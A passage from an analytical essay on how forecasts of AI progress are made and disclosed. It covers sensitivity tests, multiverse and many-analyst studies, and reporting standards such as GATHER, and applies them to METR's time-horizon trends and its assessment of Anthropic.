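| o3 | 91 days |
| GPT-5 | 91 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81 days |

GPT-4o has by far the largest effect because it came out nine months before any of the others. A fit that included models from that gap, such as o1-preview, would depend less on GPT-4o.

This test can miss outliers that come in groups. For example, the AlphaGo systems flattened Epoch AI's compute trend after 2018, but removing only one would leave the other in place. Removing whole groups, such as all the models from one developer or one half-year, can help reveal these outliers. The test also can't detect an error that all the models share. If METR had overestimated the length of every long task, removing any one model would hardly change the slope.

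### Backtesting

A backtest shows whether a set of choices would have worked in the past. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and the next month METR published a doubling time of about seven months. At that pace, the best horizon nine months later would have been 146 minutes. METR later estimated 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes, so the forecast was too low.

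A doubling time of 130.8 days does better, predicting 255 minutes, but the comparison isn't fair because METR estimated that pace from data that included Opus 4.5. Even a forecaster who avoids this mistake may use figures that nobody had at the time. METR more than halved its horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 using a newer suite, more than two years after the model's release. A backtest that starts from the revised figure gives the forecaster an advantage.

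Backtests also can't help with some of the most important choices. Past data can't show which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, because no Automated Coder exists yet. And a specification may have predicted the last six months well by luck, especially if the forecaster tried many and kept the best.

### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

The twelve waits are a very small multiverse analysis. Gelman helped introduce the method under that name in 2016, using one of the fertility studies that Gelman and Loken had discussed. The study had reported that fertility affected how religious women were, with a different effect for single women than for women in relationships. Gelman and colleagues listed defensible options for five steps in preparing the data and removed inconsistent combinations. This left 120 versions of the data from the first of the study's two experiments.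 The reported result was statistically significant in only seven.

A multiverse analysis of AI trends would also have to leave out some combinations of choices. For example, METR never ran GPT-2 or GPT-3 on its newer task suite, so nobody can calculate a trend since 2019 from that suite alone.

Analysts can display and test such results with a specification curve. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) recommends including only specifications that fit the theory, are statistically valid and don't duplicate one another. The upper part of the chart shows the estimates in order of size. Marks below each estimate show which choices produced it, so a reader can see whether, for example, all the highest estimates share a start date.

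Simonsohn and colleagues applied the method to a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They found 1,728 reasonable specifications, whose estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates had the predicted sign, but only 37 gave statistically significant support. Critics of the original study had argued about which analyses were valid. The curve made much of that argument unnecessary, because almost any small change made the result disappear, even when the most disputed choices were left alone.

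They then tested all the results together. They shuffled the names among the storms, which removes any real link between names and deaths, and reran every specification on each shuffled dataset. Comparing the real curve with the shuffled ones shows how unusual the real curve would be if names had no effect.

Shuffling makes no sense for a trend over time, but an analyst could adapt the test to a claim of acceleration. They would simulate steady growth with realistic measurement errors, run every specification on each simulated dataset and count how often the results suggested a speed-up as strong as the one in the real data. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this would account for the analyst having tried several break dates.

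### A range of results is not a probability distribution

In the twelve-cell example, six of the waits, or 50%, are shorter than two years. That share depends on which values the forecaster put in the table, so it is not the probability of reaching the target within two years. Adding METR's doubling time since 2024, 88.6 days, would add four waits, all shorter than two years, and raise the share to 63%. Adding the older suite's figure of 195.8 days instead would lower the share to 44%, even though that figure is almost identical to one already in the table.

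Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman discuss this "illusion of probability" in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* An analyst can instead treat every result as possible and ignore how often it occurs. This avoids false precision, but a single poor specification can then make the range arbitrarily wide. A forecaster who wants a probability has to weight each specification and defend the weights.

Rohrer and colleagues also warn against mixing research questions. In a political-science multiverse they cite, much of the variation came from models that were no longer justified once a critic had specified the exact question. A multiverse of AI timelines that combined forecasts of a superhuman coder with forecasts of superintelligence would have the same problem.

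Researchers can use specification curves and still disagree about which specifications are reasonable. Two groups applied the method to the same data on teenagers' well-being and digital technology, each including the analyses it considered sensible. One concluded that any association was small, while the other found a substantial negative association between social media use and girls' well-being.

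Rohrer and colleagues still find multiverse analysis useful, as long as people don't take it too seriously. For AI trends, it mainly helps identify which choices deserve the most scrutiny, and one can infer little from its range of results about how likely different outcomes are.

### When many teams analyse the same data

A multiverse contains only the options its makers thought of. Giving the same data to many teams shows what other competent people would do. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) did this with football records, and *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) did it with opinion surveys. The NARPS project did it with brain-imaging data between those two studies, and *The Failure of Blobology* summarises its results.

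| Project | Teams | Question | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silberzahn and colleagues | 29 | Do referees give more red cards to players with darker skin? | Odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93; 20 teams found a significant effect and nine did not |
| NARPS | 70 | Do nine predictions about brain activity during a decision task hold? | The share of teams answering yes ranged from about 6% to 84%, depending on the prediction |
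| Breznau and colleagues | 73 | Does immigration reduce public support for social policies? | Of 89 conclusions, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 called it untestable |

The median odds ratio in the football project was 1.31, which means that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. The full range of estimates exaggerates the teams' disagreement, because 22 of the 29 lay between 1.10 and 1.48, and the highest had a confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66. No team found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

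But Silberzahn and colleagues couldn't explain the remaining differences in the teams' results by the teams' expertise, their prior beliefs, or other teams' ratings of their methods. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position or height. Rohrer and colleagues report that a later reanalysis greatly reduced the variation by keeping only the analyses that plausibly addressed the same question.

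In the brain-imaging project, much of the disagreement came from turning continuous results into yes-or-no answers. Before the teams applied significance cutoffs, many had similar maps of brain activity. *Go Figure*, an article on how neuroscientists present images, says people usually cite the project only as evidence of disagreement and overlook this similarity.

Breznau and colleagues had the most trouble explaining their results. They recorded 107 common decisions, from the choice of survey question to the method of estimation, across 1,253 statistical models. These decisions explained only 2.6% of the variation in the numerical results, and the analysts' characteristics explained at most another 1.2%. Breznau and colleagues concluded that many small decisions, most of which analysts don't notice making, can add up to large differences in results.

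Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, thinks this is too gloomy. The teams worked with six measures of policy support and at least two of immigration, so they were testing several hypotheses rather than one. Most of their estimates were close to zero, in line with the study they were building on, and much of the variation was between models from the same team. In *Reply to Engzell* (Breznau and Rinke, 2023), the project's leaders said they had wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. They had not been looking for the best test of the hypothesis.

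Both points are compatible. A vague question probably produced much of the spread, but researchers often do start with vague questions.

Teams sometimes agree more. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* describes a 2025 project that gave researchers data from fNIRS, which measures brain activity with light. Nearly 80% of the teams agreed on the results for groups of people.

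### How far this carries over to AI trends

The football and immigration teams were looking for small effects, some of which might not exist. Growth in time horizons is so large that different teams would almost certainly all find it. They would probably disagree more about the exact doubling time, and more still about a yes-or-no question such as whether Anthropic has doubled its pace. METR's alternative estimates of Anthropic's speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so all of them imply some acceleration, but not all imply a doubling.

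A many-team study of AI trends would understate the uncertainty in one respect. If 29 teams all received METR's results, they would share its tasks, human completion times and choice of which models to test. Any errors in these would affect every team, and readers could mistake the teams' agreement for confirmation. To test those choices, some teams would have to build their own task suites, which would cost far more than reanalysing a spreadsheet.

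The danger for timelines is the one Engzell describes. Teams asked when AI will automate research would choose different events to count as automation, so their dates would differ even if they agreed about every trend. The organisers could avoid this by defining the event first. They could also run a second round in which each team chose its own definition, to see how much that choice adds to the spread of dates.

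Epoch AI's comparison of curve shapes was a partial multiverse analysis. It used four measures, four ways of preparing the data and eight curves, which make 128 combinations. The choice of measure affected Epoch's conclusions more than data preparation did. But one organisation chose all the options, and the comparison included METR's time horizons only as a single series, so it didn't test the choices METR made in producing them.

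Independent analysts, including ErnestScribbler, Moss, and Fithian and Nguyen, have also reanalysed METR's data. They have found real problems, and their work together resembles an informal many-team study. But the spread of their results is hard to interpret because they chose their own questions and could read one another's work. People are also more likely to publish a reanalysis that changes METR's findings than one that confirms them.

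Climate science may offer a better approach. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* compares many-team projects with the intercomparison studies that climate and water researchers have long used to compare predictive models. AI forecasters could likewise run several timelines models with the same starting data and definition of the event being forecast. Each group would have to set its other parameters independently, whereas many of the values in METR's simpler timelines model came from earlier models.

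## What a forecast should disclose

Readers who want to compare forecasts, or repeat one with a different start date, need information that only the forecasters have. A published forecast normally shows the specification behind it. Readers also need to know which alternatives the forecasters rejected and how much the result changes under the defensible ones. They need the data and code, a record of corrections, and some idea of what would change the forecasters' minds.

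Outsiders find it especially hard to reconstruct when an analyst made each choice. Suppose two analysts publish the same doubling time for the same 14 models. One chose the start date a year ago, and the other chose it last week after trying five dates. The first result deserves more trust, but the charts look identical, so readers can't tell which is which unless the analysts explain how and when they chose the date.

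### Written rules in other fields

Researchers who estimate health statistics, such as child mortality, often have to combine incomplete surveys and records using a statistical model. *Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting* (Stevens, Alkema and colleagues, 2016), known as the GATHER statement, lists 18 items that such studies should report. Researchers have to give their rules for including data, identify any exclusion that didn't follow a rule and explain how they chose between candidate models. They also have to say which sources of uncertainty their intervals cover and which they omit. If they are updating an earlier estimate, they have to explain why it changed. According to WHO, the checklist is meant for studies that combine several kinds of source, but other researchers may find it useful. It would suit extrapolations of AI trends well, since these also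 mix measurements with expert estimates.

The Government Analysis Function's *AQuA Book* (2025), which British civil servants follow, recommends keeping a log of assumptions. Each entry should describe an assumption, quantify its effect and reliability, and record who made it, when and why, and who signed it off. The documentation should also list the methods the analysts considered and any conditions under which the analysis stops being valid. Someone independent of the analyst must check the work, and the amount of checking should depend on what is at stake.

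A log like this would be particularly useful for timelines models, in which a few guessed numbers can determine the date. For example, an entry for the speed-up per doubling in the original AI 2027 model would have shown that lowering it from 10% to 5% delayed Lifland's central date by 14 months.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, gives its authors a fixed vocabulary for probability. "Likely" means at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. Authors separately rate their confidence in a finding, based on the strength of the evidence and how well it agrees.

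In November, METR wrote that a true speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times at Anthropic would not have been surprising, but it gave no probability. Mowshowitz summarised this as a "CI", or confidence interval. If METR had called the range from 1.3 to 3 "likely" in the IPCC's sense, readers would have known that it saw up to a one-in-three chance of a value outside that range.

Andrea Saltelli and colleagues proposed sensitivity auditing in 2013 for models that inform policy. An ordinary sensitivity analysis varies a model's numbers. An auditor also looks for unstated assumptions, asks whose interests the framing serves, and checks whether the modelers made their inputs look more certain than they are. Such an audit could have caught AI 2027's 10% assumption, which had no uncertainty attached to it in the model.

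In preregistration, researchers file their hypothesis, exclusion rules and main analysis in advance, and must label any other analysis as exploratory. For a forecast, the plan would name the event, the deadline, the probability and the evidence that will settle the question. For a trend, it would fix the frontier filter, start date and curve for models that nobody has tested yet. Epoch AI did part of this when it chose six months as the main test period for its eight curves before seeing which curve each period favoured.

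### Standards for AI evaluations

AI has reporting standards of its own, but they mainly cover individual evaluations. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) mentions two that METR staff helped write. STREAM lists what companies should report to show that their evaluations are rigorous, and so far focuses on chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators.

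Under STREAM, a company explains how it built and scored a test, how it tried to get the best performance from the model, and how people performed on the same test. These disclosures would make each point on a trend chart more reliable, but they wouldn't cover an analyst's decisions about how to draw a trend through the points. For example, a company could follow STREAM for every model and still pick the start date that makes its progress look fastest.

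A standard for trends would also have to require authors to say whether they tested old and new models under the same conditions. ARC Prize's list of ARC-AGI-3 results shows why, since it mixes two setups in one column.

### What forecasters publish now

METR's January update comes fairly close to these standards. METR had changed its testing software as well as its tasks, so either could have moved the results. To separate the effects, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. The new software raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 minutes to 164 but lowered GPT-4o's from 9.2 minutes to 6. The software change alone shortens the doubling time implied between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 from 113 days to 102. The effect is small, but outsiders can check it only because METR published both sets of results.

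METR also publishes the data behind its trends. Korenblit used it to refit them with a breakpoint and posted the complete code. Korenblit then allowed for larger errors in the experts' estimates of task length, which made little difference. Outsiders can't repeat the steps that produced the data, because METR keeps most of its tasks private. It has good reason to, since developers could otherwise train on them.

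METR's main shortcoming is how it chooses tasks. It says the trend changed partly because it updated its task suite "without having a rigid selection criteria", and that the update showed how important it is to define which tasks it wants to measure. Until it publishes such a definition, outsiders can't judge whether a new task makes the suite more representative or just different.

Epoch AI publishes its database, grades the uncertainty of each compute estimate, and has reported growth with and without the AlphaGo systems. But these disclosures are spread across several pages, and "frontier" means different things on different pages. Epoch AI could fix this by briefly stating the filter it used beside each growth rate.

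The AI Futures Project publishes its models' parameters, grades its own past predictions and has paid a critic for finding mistakes. When it released its new model in December 2025, it also included a table estimating how many years each change had added to the forecast. Its update the following April had no such table. Including one in every update would make the forecasts much easier to follow.

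AI companies often publish striking figures with less support. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The caveat is honest and appears next to the figure, but it doesn't include an estimate of the true gain. Thomas Kwa tries to estimate it in a July post listed on METR's *Notes* page. He argues that under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase implies that coding agents more than double what an individual researcher can do.

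Anthropic has also published a fourfold productivity figure, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses how to interpret it. The figure could mean that AI helps as much as if every technical employee could do four hours' work in an hour, including in meetings and when thinking. An effect that large is very unlikely, according to the post. Employees might have been thinking only of a narrower task, such as writing code, and the figure would then be much weaker evidence about the pace of research.

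Companies also have an interest in how people read these numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code* notes that the eightfold figure and others were self-reported and unaudited, and that they appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public. That doesn't make them wrong, but a forecast that uses them should disclose the company's interest. GATHER requires authors to name their funders for a similar reason.

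An outside review can find errors that readers would miss. When METR examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. METR also notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the survey.

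Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could verify or refute. Much of what they publish about the pace of progress has the same problem. An auditor can check whether engineers merged eight times as much code, but not whether AI made them "four times more productive" until somebody defines the phrase.

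### Evidence that readers can't see

Some of the best evidence about AI progress is confidential, and METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows how far an outside evaluator can make up for that. The terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

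METR also disclosed its relationship with Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests for information, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. The METR team wasn't unanimous about the doubling, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

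A redaction notice is most reassuring when nothing important is missing. After METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, Sato listed what METR had withheld, including details of a checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. None of it had affected METR's conclusions, so readers could judge the report from its published text. Readers of the Anthropic assessment know that important evidence is missing, but they can't check how METR interpreted it.

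The redactions probably affect METR's claims about causes and future progress more than its overall estimate of about two, which is easier to check. METR's analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores is public, and its result of 1.9 agrees with that estimate. METR also attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck ahead, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, though METR found much of the redacted evidence ambiguous.

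According to METR, Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that could help competitors speed up their work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic lists compute and training details as examples of what it can't share publicly, and says it gives evaluators deep access instead. The argument is reasonable, since an account of what sped up Anthropic's research could help rivals speed up theirs. But a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing, and the public couldn't tell which it was hiding.

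*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that extra training compute might explain Claude Mythos Preview's high score, but it had no reliable compute estimates for Anthropic's recent models. METR had access to the internal figures and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the wider acceleration.

METR could make a future assessment easier to judge by giving its estimate twice, once from the public evidence alone and once from everything it saw. The difference would show how much the confidential evidence mattered. A second team could analyse the same evidence without seeing METR's conclusions. Anthropic could release some of the material after a year or two, when newer methods had made it less valuable to competitors.

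### The costs of disclosure

Readers often skip long caveats, and a headline figure is easily repeated without them. Natural 20's newsletter article *The scariest chart in AI* says that Claude Opus 4.5 could "reliably" complete tasks that take experts more than five hours, but that figure refers to a 50% success rate. The article gives 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, although METR's corrected estimate is about 12. It also attributes the forecast of 99% automation by 2032 to "METR's own forecasting model", but METR published that model among notes that it labels rough, unpolished and speculative.

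News summaries and titles have little room for qualifications. According to the summary of the AP story on METR's assessment, Anthropic is developing AI "around twice as quickly" as a year ago. The summary gives no range and omits METR's restriction to well-specified tasks. The full title of the forum post *METR Time Horizons* includes "Now 10x/Year", but METR's January doubling times correspond to growth of 3.6-fold, 6.9-fold or 17-fold a year, depending on the start date.

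The best protection is to put the range and the main restriction in the headline figure. "Benchmark scores are rising 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast" is only slightly longer than "AI progress has doubled". The full range is appropriate here because, as Brinsa reports, METR found that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. When one specification is clearly better than the rest, authors should give its result first and then the range.

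Preregistration also has a more technical problem, because benchmarks stop giving reliable measurements before forecasts come due. Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 was precise enough to score when it was made. But METR now considers measurements above 16 hours on the task suite used at the time unreliable, and the later figure of about 40 hours comes from a changed set of tasks. The forecast was clearly too low if the new tasks count, but it didn't specify whether they should.

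A forecaster has to specify which version of METR's task suite will count and what happens if METR retires it, for example that the forecast will be void or that a named person will decide. The forecast could include a rule for converting scores between suites, but a single multiplier wouldn't work, because METR's expanded suite lowered GPT-4's horizon and raised GPT-5's. Stating the forecast relative to a named model helps only a little, because the ratios between models also change. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old suite and 1.5 times on the new one.

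Full documentation also takes time that small research groups may not have. The Government Analysis Function deals with this by matching the amount of checking to the consequences of an error. An estimate that could trigger a company's safety commitments needs a signed log of every assumption, but a blog post about next year's benchmark scores doesn't.

### A one-page form

A forecast can disclose the essentials in a short form. The one below is filled in for METR's January 2026 update, whose doubling times many people use in forecasts. The update gives no arrival date, so the form adds dates for a one-month horizon (167 working hours), calculated from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025.

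| Item | What to report | METR's January 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Quantity, event and success rate | 50% time horizon on a suite of mainly software tasks; no event |
| Headline figure | The main result | Doubling every 196.5 days since 2019 |
| Other specifications | Results of other defensible choices | 130.8 days since 2023; 88.6 days since 2024 |
| Effect on the date | Earliest and latest arrival | February 2027 to July 2028, with September 2027 for the middle pace |
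| Intervals | What they cover and omit | 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023, none for the other two; covers the choice of tasks and attempts, but not human times or the shape of the curve |
| Models | Which are in or out, and why | 14 of 33 rerun; the rest were unavailable, needed different software or were far from the frontier; old scores kept for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 |
| Weakest input | What the authors had to guess | Human times for 26 of the 31 longest tasks |
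| Fixed in advance | Choices made before seeing the data | Not stated; no rigid criteria for selecting tasks |
| Data and code | What others can rerun | Results and analysis public; most tasks private |
| Corrections | What changed and by how much | Old and new suites compared; a correction in March lowered recent horizons by up to 20% |
| Expiry | When to stop using the result | No limit in the update; METR now calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable |
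| Interests | Who paid and who benefits | Not stated |
| Change of mind | Results that would overturn the claim | Not stated |

METR already had the information for most of these rows, so completing the form would have taken little extra work. The last row would have required a new decision. Sarma and colleagues recommend tying such decisions to observable events. For example, they suggest that forecasters with long timelines should revise their assumptions if AI independently completes software projects lasting several weeks.

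METR could have used its own three doubling times in the same way. Extrapolating the trends since 2019, 2023 and 2024 gives horizons of about 19, 37 and 93 hours a year after Opus 4.5. METR could have said in January that a result near 19 hours would favour the trend since 2019, and one near 93 hours the trend since 2024. The roughly 40 hours reported in November 2026 is closest to the 37 hours from the trend since 2023, although the change of tasks makes this a loose test.
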